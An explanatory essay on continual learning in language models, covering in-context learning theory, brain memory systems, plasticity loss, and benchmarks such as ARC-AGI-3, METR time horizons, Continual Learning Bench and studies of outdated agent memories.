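Consider an attention layer whose keys are the inputs xᵢ, whose values are the answers yᵢ and whose query is x. If it simply multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query, then adds up the results, it outputs Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x). This is the same formula, apart from a constant factor that the layer's weights can supply. The layer therefore gives the output a freshly trained model would have given, without any change to its weights.

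With facts A and C in the context and η = 1, the step gives w = (1, 0), which answers both correctly. With A and B it gives w = (0.5, 0.5), which still gets B wrong because the inputs overlap and one step isn't enough. More layers can take more steps. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) constructs weights that do this, and finds that small transformers trained on such problems learn weights that match the construction. Trained networks with several layers also learned to transform the data, which made them faster than plain gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of this simplified attention can do no better than a single step on random linear regression problems.

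The assumptions are restrictive. The attention is linear, so it leaves out the softmax, which ordinary transformers use to turn matches into proportions. The problems are linear regressions with a squared loss, and the researchers trained the networks only on these. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) notes that later work extended the constructions to other standard methods, including ridge regression and Lasso, but questions whether basic self-attention is suitable for in-context learning in general. The results prove that a network with frozen weights can carry out a learning algorithm on the contents of its context. They suggest, but don't show, that a large language model does something similar when it reads eight invoices and infers the cost code for a ninth.

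Even where the proof applies, the small model w exists only in the numbers the network computes while it runs, and it disappears with the context.

### Fast and slow memory in brains

Brains face the same choice between quick storage and lasting change. The influential theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995, holds that brains have a separate system for each. In their account, the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, records particular events quickly and gives similar events patterns of activity that overlap little. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which let it pick up general structure but make it vulnerable to interference. The hippocampus later replays its records, partly during sleep, and the neocortex gradually absorbs them, mixed with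 older material.

McClelland and colleagues illustrated the need for mixing with a small neural network already trained on facts about birds and fish. They taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. Training on the penguin alone was quick but damaged what the network had learned about other animals. Mixing the penguin in with the old examples made learning slower but did little damage. The same happens in the two-weight model when training alternates between A and B.

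Henry Molaison, the best-known patient in memory research, had much of his hippocampus removed on both sides of his brain in 1953 to treat epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and his intelligence was normal, but he forgot new events within minutes. He kept most of his older memories and could still learn some motor skills. Over several days he got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. His case is strong evidence that people can lose the ability to form new memories of events without losing the ability to reason.

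In 2016 McClelland, Dharshan Kumaran and Demis Hassabis revised the theory to allow the neocortex to learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. Experiments with rats had suggested that it could. The interference formula similarly implies that an update does little harm when it agrees with what has already been learned.

For language models, saved notes resemble the fast system and the weights resemble the slow one. A deployed assistant usually lacks the transfer between them. The background jobs that OpenAI and Anthropic call dreaming improve text but don't change the weights. The theory explains how the brain may avoid interference, which makes a similar two-part design plausible for AI. It doesn't prove that AI needs one, and engineers have options that evolution doesn't, such as keeping an exact copy of the old weights.

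### Networks that stop learning

A network that keeps training may lose its plasticity, the opposite problem to forgetting, and become slow to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training networks on a long series of image problems. In each problem, the network had to learn to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The problems were all about equally hard, so falling scores meant that the network was getting worse at learning. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy early on, but by the 2,000th problem they scored close to or below a simple linear model.

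In another experiment by Dohare and colleagues, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement learning method did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. With constant friction, the same method improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Most of the network's units had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues kept the networks plastic by penalising large weights or by continually resetting a few little-used units, so neural networks don't have to lose plasticity, though none of these networks was a language model.

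*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the effect in transformers trained on text. The models had 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding the vocabulary tables. Each was trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and the cycle was repeated up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't in the cycle, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. At first, training on the other languages usually helped the copy learn faster. Later it began to slow learning, immediately after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights.

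The turning point followed a power law,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to get worse. A model ten times larger therefore lasts only about 6.7 times as long. The formula predicts a turning point after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This roughly agrees with earlier work by other researchers, who found that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training and saw no consistent sign of this at 7 billion weights.

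For a model with 100 billion weights, the same formula gives about 80 trillion tokens. This is only a rough guide, because such a model is some 300 times larger than any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained. But if it is anywhere near right, one shop's corrections could never make a large model lose plasticity, and forgetting is the more urgent obstacle to teaching it about the shop. Plasticity matters more to a developer who wants to keep training the same model for years. The changes in learning speed were also small, at a few per cent or less in the larger models.

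The cause of the loss of plasticity is still unknown. The weights tended to grow, and many units became nearly inactive, including over 95% of those in one layer of the 53-million-weight model. Some attention heads spread their attention almost evenly or concentrated it on very few tokens. None of these changes matched the loss in every model. Sudden switches between languages can't be the whole explanation, because three small models also got worse when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

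### The big world hypothesis

Forgetting and loss of plasticity make continual learning difficult, but Sutton and Javed argue that it is necessary. Their big world hypothesis, as the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023) summarised it from a talk by Javed, is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent couldn't represent the best behaviour even with unlimited data. Sutton adds in the Sequoia Capital interview that the world must be larger than any one mind because it contains many other minds. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and it does best if it keeps adjusting them to the part of the world it is currently in.

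Suppose the right answer to a daily question is 1 for 90 days, then 0 for 90 days, and so on, and an agent can store only one number and can't see the date. The best fixed number is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the agent instead stores yesterday's right answer and repeats it, it makes one mistake every 90 days, for an average error of about 0.011. An agent large enough to represent the whole cycle could make no mistakes with a fixed rule. If the right answer depended on a daily coin toss, repeating yesterday's answer would have an average error of 0.5, twice that of the best fixed number. So the argument for continual adjustment requires that the agent is too small to represent its whole world and that the near future resembles the recent past.

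*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) turns the hypothesis into two requirements for a test environment. Extra capacity should always improve performance, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, prove that a problem of this kind exists. They treat the agent as a small program running inside a much larger computation, so its world is always bigger than it is. The agent's goal is to maximise "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In the version they test, the score is the prediction error of a frozen copy of the agent minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. An agent that stops learning scores zero, since the two copies are then the same. The theorem is sound, but the goal rewards continual learning almost by definition, so the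 theorem can't show that bookkeeping or programming has the same structure. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the more modest claim that in many decision problems the agent is too small to find the best policy and has to keep adapting.

The hypothesis also leaves open whether the adjustment should happen in the weights or in the context. The small agent could do just as well with frozen weights and a fixed rule, "repeat the last answer in the context". Sutton argues that training a language model forms a great many new concepts in its weights, and that this should continue during use. Javed agrees that some experience can stay in the context, but thinks the weights must change too. He gives the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn it by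 watching their feet. It is hard to imagine written notes replacing that practice. He also objects to Cursor's frequent retraining, which pools the reactions of many users, because he wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns.

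## Tests of reasoning within a single context

Sutton and Javed want models whose weights keep changing, but models with frozen weights have already become very good at working through one problem at a time. Some of the improvement comes from training models to reason for longer, and some from software that keeps more of their earlier work in the context.

### Why more reasoning helps

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it answers at once, it has to fit the whole solution into very little calculation. With a chain of thought, it can work out one step, write it down and use it in the next. It also has room to check its work. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently. Its chance of getting the whole problem right is

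0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right, so its chance of solving a 20-step problem is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If it rereads each step and corrects 80% of its mistakes, it gets 99% of the steps right, and its chance of solving the problem rises to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. The model's weights are the same in both cases.

Models don't check their work well just because they have room to, so developers train them to do it before release, using reinforcement learning. The model might write ten attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. If three are right, and the reward is 1 or 0 minus the group's average, right attempts earn 0.7 and wrong ones −0.3. The policy gradient is the one Cursor used, except that it now covers the chain of thought z as well as the answer y:

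∇_θ J(θ) = E[R · (∇_θ log π_θ(z | c, x) + ∇_θ log π_θ(y | c, x, z))]

Over many problems, habits such as testing a result or dropping a bad approach become more likely, because they tend to come before right answers.

The method works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

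The ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles show the effect of reasoning fairly clearly. In the original version, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models that answered without a chain of thought still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026, years after the puzzles came out, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had made the first real progress. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the winner of the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% with a small model that used test-time training, which temporarily changed its weights. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

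Some of that rise may come from training on similar puzzles before release. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, used the benchmark's mapping from numbers to colours, although the prompt didn't include it.

### A proof by GPT-5.6 Sol

Practice on similar puzzles can't explain all of the models' successes, because they have also solved problems that nobody had solved before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s.

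The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A bridge is a line whose removal would cut one part of the graph off from the rest. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of closed loops such that each line belongs to exactly two of them. In a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, since each edge borders two faces. The hard cases are graphs that can't be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing, which have no obvious faces to use.

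The proof was new, but finding it would not by itself have changed GPT-5.6 Sol's weights. A mathematician who had found the proof would start the next problem in graph theory with a better sense of which methods work and which only look promising. The model would have that advantage only if its context contained the proof or notes about it.

### Tasks that take a person days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes.

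Researchers estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and H is the horizon, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, chosen here only for illustration, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, and 20% of those that take 108 hours. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can be relied on for 27-hour tasks. Nor does it mean that the model works for 27 hours, since the hours measure human effort and the model may finish much sooner.

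METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons had been about an hour in March 2025, and publicly available models had since reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

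Completing a task that long involves a good deal of learning within the context. Suppose a programmer needs 27 hours to change an unfamiliar program, including 15 to learn how it works. A second change of the same size might then take only 12 hours. A model that starts the second change with an empty context has to learn how the program works again, so completing the first gives it no advantage. METR's measure scores tasks separately, so it can't show whether a model would benefit from having made the first change.

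The loss may be small when everything the model needs is in the code, because it can reread a large program in minutes. It is more serious when the information isn't written down, as with the bookshop's refund rule. This could be one reason why models do less well in workplaces than on benchmarks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI looked at research tasks that its staff gave its agents in October 2026 and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of them without help, which is much lower than a 27-hour horizon would suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, since benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade as a success or failure. Both this messiness and missing local knowledge could contribute, and OpenAI's overall percentage can't separate their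 effects.

### Using rules supplied in the prompt

When the missing information is in the context, the model still has to use it correctly. *CL-bench* (2026), by Dou and colleagues, describes a benchmark that tests this. It is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, despite the similar name. The CL-bench benchmark has 1,899 tasks, written by human experts, whose contexts contain knowledge that is either new or too obscure for a model to have learned well in training. Some tasks require reasoning about an unfamiliar field, and others require applying a system of rules, following a procedure or drawing conclusions from data. Contexts average 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000.

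Dou and colleagues checked that the contexts were necessary by removing them from 1,000 tasks. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models they tested, solved only 0.9% without the contexts and 23.7% with them. The average across all ten models with the contexts was 17.2%. GPT-5.1's improvement is good evidence that a frozen model can apply information it didn't have before, though it still failed on most of the tasks.

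The strict scoring may make the failures look worse than they are. Each task has nearly 17 requirements on average, or about 31,600 in total, and counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. A model that met each requirement independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks, so a score of 23.7% doesn't mean that the model ignored three-quarters of what it read. Strict scoring is still reasonable, because in many jobs an answer that gets most of a rule system right is still wrong.

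*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements to the task or its context, most to an explicit statement. Only 0.4% could not be derived from the context, so the models usually had the information they needed. Yet twelve existing methods for helping models use a context gave only limited gains over including the whole text in the prompt. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1, so the original scores are a poor guide to the best current performance.

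Even a perfect score would leave open whether the model could use the same rules tomorrow, since the benchmark supplies them in the prompt.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning within a game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is harder to classify, because the player has to discover the rules through its own actions. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The official prompt tells the model to try to win the game, but doesn't explain what winning involves. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

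The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The cap of 115% stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The foundation first used the second-best human player as the standard. It now uses the upper median of those who complete the level because, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the earlier standard gave luck too much influence.

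Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last, and the game's score can't exceed the total weight of the levels completed. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people on each level scores 25%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason at any length before each move without losing points.

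At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It could have reached that average by completing the first level at human speed in about one game in 13, and nothing else. Later models did far better, as scores from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, show:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
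| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2's standard score was 79% in November, before the latest results. ARC Prize lists the model at 97.7% without naming the setup, but this is probably an adapted score, because the listed figures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapted scores.

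The two setups differ in what the model can keep from one move to the next. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible reply and, according to The Decoder, discards its reasoning after each action. The adapted setup also keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises older parts of a long conversation. OpenAI had argued for these changes in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture, scored 7.8%. In OpenAI's tests, the changes roughly tripled the model's score.

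In one of the games, cd82, the player has to turn a container and pour paint from it to reproduce a picture. When Claude Opus 4.7 played it in the spring, it had identified the action that turned the container by its fourth step and the one that poured the paint by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was kept, but it was a newer model, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

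ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes a cleaner comparison, because it gives results for one model in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, so more reasoning didn't always help. In the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off and 98.6% at maximum effort. Keeping more of its earlier work in the context helped much more than thinking longer about each move. The weights θ were the same throughout, and only the context c changed.

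ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models on equal terms and tests whether they can decide what to write down. GPT-6 Astra developed a compact shorthand for its notes, recording object positions, the rules it had worked out and its planned next steps. The adapted setup is closer to what human players experience, since people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. In that setup, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

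Playing a single game looks a lot like continual learning, because the model's experience on early levels helps it on later ones, and it has to keep using the old rules as it learns new ones. But this learning happens in the context, and the foundation scores the model on games that are new to it, so the score doesn't measure whether the model improves from one game to the next.

The design also limits what a model could usefully carry over from one game to the next. The foundation wanted every game to be new, so as a practical check it asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. A player might still learn general habits, such as testing every key at the start, but one game's rules should be of little use in the next. Work in a bookshop is different because most refunds follow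 the same rules from one day to the next.

The rise from 0.50% to 81.2% came from newer models, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it reflects general reasoning and how much reflects training on similar games. The foundation tries to limit the effect of such training by testing on private games that differ from the public ones. It also acknowledges that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

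## Tests of frontier systems over sequences of related tasks

A test of learning from one task to the next needs tasks that share something the model couldn't have known beforehand. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet this requirement, because its designers wanted every game to be new. In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench, which they built to meet the requirement.

### How Continual Learning Bench works

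The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences. The problems in a sequence share a hidden structure, so a system that discovers it should find the later problems easier. Something also changes along the way, so learning one pattern and repeating it isn't enough.

| Sequence | Length | What a system can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels transmitters use, even when silent | More channels become active |
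| Software repair | 19 bug reports | How a program is laid out and tested | A second program replaces the first |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets | What governs survival in a fictional disease | Each study measures different things under different names |
| Database questions | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean | A migration alters the database |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Opponents change, and two return |
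| Sales forecasts | 12 years | Growth rates and price effects in a furniture chain | Data comes from a different shop each year |

Two of the researchers reviewed every sequence. Two or three specialists in the field then checked that the work was realistic and that knowledge from early problems would measurably help with later ones. Each specialist spent about two hours per round of review. According to the benchmark's website, work on human scores is continuing for some sequences, so nobody yet knows how far the systems fall short of people.

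In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews without a description of the tables. The columns have obscure names, such as "vrf" for whether the reviewer really bought the product. Prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. If it uses q queries and answers correctly, its score is

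r = 1 − q/15

and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that needs three queries to find the right column therefore scores 0.80, and one that remembers the column and needs only one query scores 0.93.

After question 20, a migration changes the database. A new column holds the updated electronics prices, but the old column remains. The migration also adds "_legacy" to one table's name, removes some of its rows, and creates a new table to replace it. An agent that relies on its old notes may query the old column and get a plausible but wrong answer without an error message.

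The benchmark's gain metric divides the difference between a system's stateful and stateless scores by the most it could have improved:

gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Gain is the share of the gap to a perfect score that a system closes with experience. If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%. On the database questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.163 when stateless and 0.375 with its full history in the context, a gain of 25.3%. A system's overall gain is its average gain over the six sequences.

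The researchers ran each system five times on every sequence, changing the order of the problems where the design allowed it. They generally ran OpenAI's Codex only once because of the cost, and they ran each stateless baseline once.

### Full histories and memory systems

All the systems in the first round of tests stored their experience as text and left the model weights unchanged. The simplest kept the whole history in the context. Others used either a notepad or Mem0, software that extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and summarise it as it grows.

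| System | Model | Gain (95% interval) | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
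| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history gained the most, while ACE cost twice as much for a third of the gain. Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model and at the same price, so the results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The notepad had mixed results, though it helped Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly more than the full history did.

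ACE's weakness is clearest in radio monitoring. A transmitter can fall silent for many scans, so a system has to remember channels it can't currently detect. A list of every channel seen so far would help a lot, but ACE gained almost nothing. GPT-5.4 with its full history raised its average score on the same scans from 0.22 to 0.51.

Experience sometimes made a system worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 with its notepad.

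The records of individual runs show several ways this can happen. Some systems held on to wrong early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Others gave too much weight to the latest result. One agent forecasting furniture sales decided it had predicted too many king-size beds in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. The next year it decided it had predicted too few, and forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580 by 2040. Both times, it gave the latest result more weight than what it already knew about long-run demand there.

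Spurious rules were a particular danger in the disease studies because each study enrols an unrepresentative group of patients. A pattern in a hospital's records may depend more on who goes to hospital than on how the disease develops. A system has to combine several studies to correct for this, and none did it well. In one dataset, the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups were missing. The agent had seen those variables in earlier studies and had relevant material in its notepad, but it didn't apply that experience. It decided that the 28 groups belonged to another study and gave them all the same survival figures.

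### Comparing models within a family

Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from experience than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. This may be evidence that learning from experience is separate from reasoning ability, but both comparisons are uncertain. The intervals for the two Claude models overlap, so that difference could be chance. The intervals for the two Gemini models don't overlap, but they exclude any error in the stateless baselines, each of which comes from a single run.

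The total scores that Asawa and colleagues publish are enough to work out the gain on each sequence for a model with its full history:

| Sequence | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24.0% | 19.7% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Software repair | 22.6% | 14.7% | −2.9% | −12.6% |
| Disease studies | 6.9% | −2.8% | 14.1% | −23.3% |
| Database questions | 25.3% | 28.3% | 31.5% | 19.4% |
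| Poker | 2.8% | −4.2% | −10.8% | 3.0% |
| Sales forecasts | 70.9% | 61.1% | 47.7% | 31.6% |
| Average | 25.4% | 19.5% | 16.4% | 6.2% |

More than half of the difference between the Gemini models comes from the disease studies. Without that sequence, Flash's average gain is 16.9% and Pro's is 12.1%. The baselines for the disease studies are also unreliable. Five of the systems use GPT-5.4, and their stateless totals on these studies range from 0.38 to 1.38 out of a possible 3.24. Some of this variation may come from differences in the surrounding software, but the variation is large enough to produce a measured gain or loss where experience had little effect.

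The scaling could also have distorted the comparison, because a rise of 0.15 counts as a 25% gain for a system that starts at 0.40 and a 50% gain for one that starts at 0.70. Dividing the improvement by the maximum score instead gives averages of 17.0% for Sonnet and 13.2% for Opus, and 12.2% for Flash and 5.1% for Pro, so the order within each family stays the same.

A more serious problem is that Opus wasn't clearly the better model on these problems. Its stateless score, measured without experience from earlier tasks, was lower than Sonnet's on four of the six sequences and higher only on software repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stateless score was lower than Flash's on three sequences and higher on two. When a larger model does worse both with and without experience, that is poor evidence that continual learning and reasoning are separate abilities.

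Radio monitoring gives a cleaner comparison because every system had almost the same stateless score, about 0.22. Reasoning about the current scan cannot reveal a silent channel. With their full histories, GPT-5.4 reached 0.51, Sonnet 0.41, and Opus and both Gemini models 0.37. Models that scored the same on isolated scans therefore benefited differently from the same kind of experience. But the difference between the two Claude models is within the noise and the two Gemini models tied, so these results don't support the idea that the larger model in a family learns less.

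Results from newer models might settle the question, but in late November 2026 the leaderboard kept by Asawa and colleagues still listed the same twelve systems. Its averages, including 24.1% for Sonnet and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, differ somewhat from the paper's, but the order within each family is the same.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, did compare newer models with older ones from the same companies. Their agents worked through sequences of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. Each agent ran both stateful, with its conversation and files from earlier problems, and stateless. The researchers converted the results to a common scale on which 100 is perfect:

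| Model | Final score without experience | Change in final score with experience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 |

In these tests, the newer Claude and GPT models were stronger from a fresh start but gained less. Only Sonnet 4.6's final results improved much, and its median improvement was just 1.3 points, so a few problems account for most of its average improvement. Most of the comparisons are also based on a single pair of runs.

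All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. A quarter of the way through the time limit, their best solutions scored on average 24.0 points higher than when they started fresh. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Much of the early advantage came from submitting a first working solution sooner, and no agent kept an advantage once the researchers adjusted for the timing and quality of that first solution.

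Qin and colleagues suggest that stronger models had less room to benefit from experience because they already did well without it. In these problems, an agent can recover much of what it has forgotten by experimenting with the data, but it can't recover a silent radio channel that way. Better reasoning can therefore make experience less useful on one kind of task without changing its usefulness on another. A small gain from experience may mean that a model learns poorly, or that it could work out the answer anyway.

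### When the stored facts go out of date

An outdated memory can be worse for an agent than no memory at all. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a stream of 160 tasks in which an agent has to choose a tool. Partway through, the tool that used to work stops working and a different one works instead. An agent whose memory only added new entries did well before the change, but afterward it succeeded on 21% of tasks, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory.

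These figures come from a fixed program used in place of a language model to keep random variation in a model's answers from affecting the comparison. They show that a memory design can fail in this way, but they don't measure how often a current model would follow an outdated note. A model might detect that the tool had stopped working and try something else.

The condition for harm is simple. Let p be the probability that an outdated note reaches the context, f the probability that the model follows it, and b the improvement that comes from notes that are still correct. Under the simplifying assumptions that Zhou and colleagues make, memory is worse than no memory when

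p · f > b

Suppose an outdated note reaches the context half the time, the model follows it in 60% of those cases, and the correct notes raise success by 20 percentage points. The outdated notes then reduce success by 30 points, so the memory lowers it by 10 points overall. Better retrieval won't help if it also finds the outdated note more often, which can happen because an old address matches a question about someone's address as well as the new one does.

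A memory that replaced old notes also scored 21% in the tool test. It replaced an entry only after the agent succeeded with a different tool, which rarely happened when the agent kept following the old entry. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which withdraws an entry after repeated failures and keeps it in an archive, scored 95%, with most of its errors in the first few tasks after the change.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a test with a real language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in which new facts directly contradicted old ones. The model answered 58.3% of questions correctly when the memory kept everything and 89.0% when newer facts replaced older ones, the same score as with the more elaborate method. If the bookkeeper tells the assistant that the shop has changed its refund rule, overwriting the old note is enough. But if the only sign of the change is that the accountant keeps rejecting the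 entries, the assistant needs a way to trace those rejections to the note that caused them.

Systems can also have difficulty finding the right note to replace. In *StaleBench* (2026), one method with GLM-4.6 put the current version of a fact first 95.3% of the time, but only 71.3% when the system had less help matching updates to older entries. When an update used a short form of a name, the system often failed to find the entry under the full name and left the old version in place. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found in records of agents' work that when an outdated value and a current one both reach the context without dates, an agent may average them, ask the user or choose the old one.

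Other changes never appear in any single record. For example, whether a customer still has credit on a gift voucher may depend on two purchases, a refund and an expiry date. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems on such questions, and all four did worse than an ordinary keyword search of the history. The same model answered 96.0% correctly when given the relevant records, so it could do the reasoning, and most of the failure came from not getting the right information into the context.

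### Raw logs and summarised notes

Memory software can store a full record of what happened or a summary of what seemed important. The summary takes less work to read, but each rewrite can lose or distort information. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes research in which a model repeatedly consolidated an agent's notes. The notes helped at first, but the agent later did worse than it would have with no memory.

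*Useful memories become faulty* examines how GPT-5.4's notes get worse when it has to rewrite them after every puzzle. The model merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle into one rule that suited none of them well. When it could choose whether to consolidate its notes, it kept a clean set of examples for each of the six kinds, but only after 568 puzzles. The model could tell the kinds apart, so the forced rewriting caused at least part of the damage.

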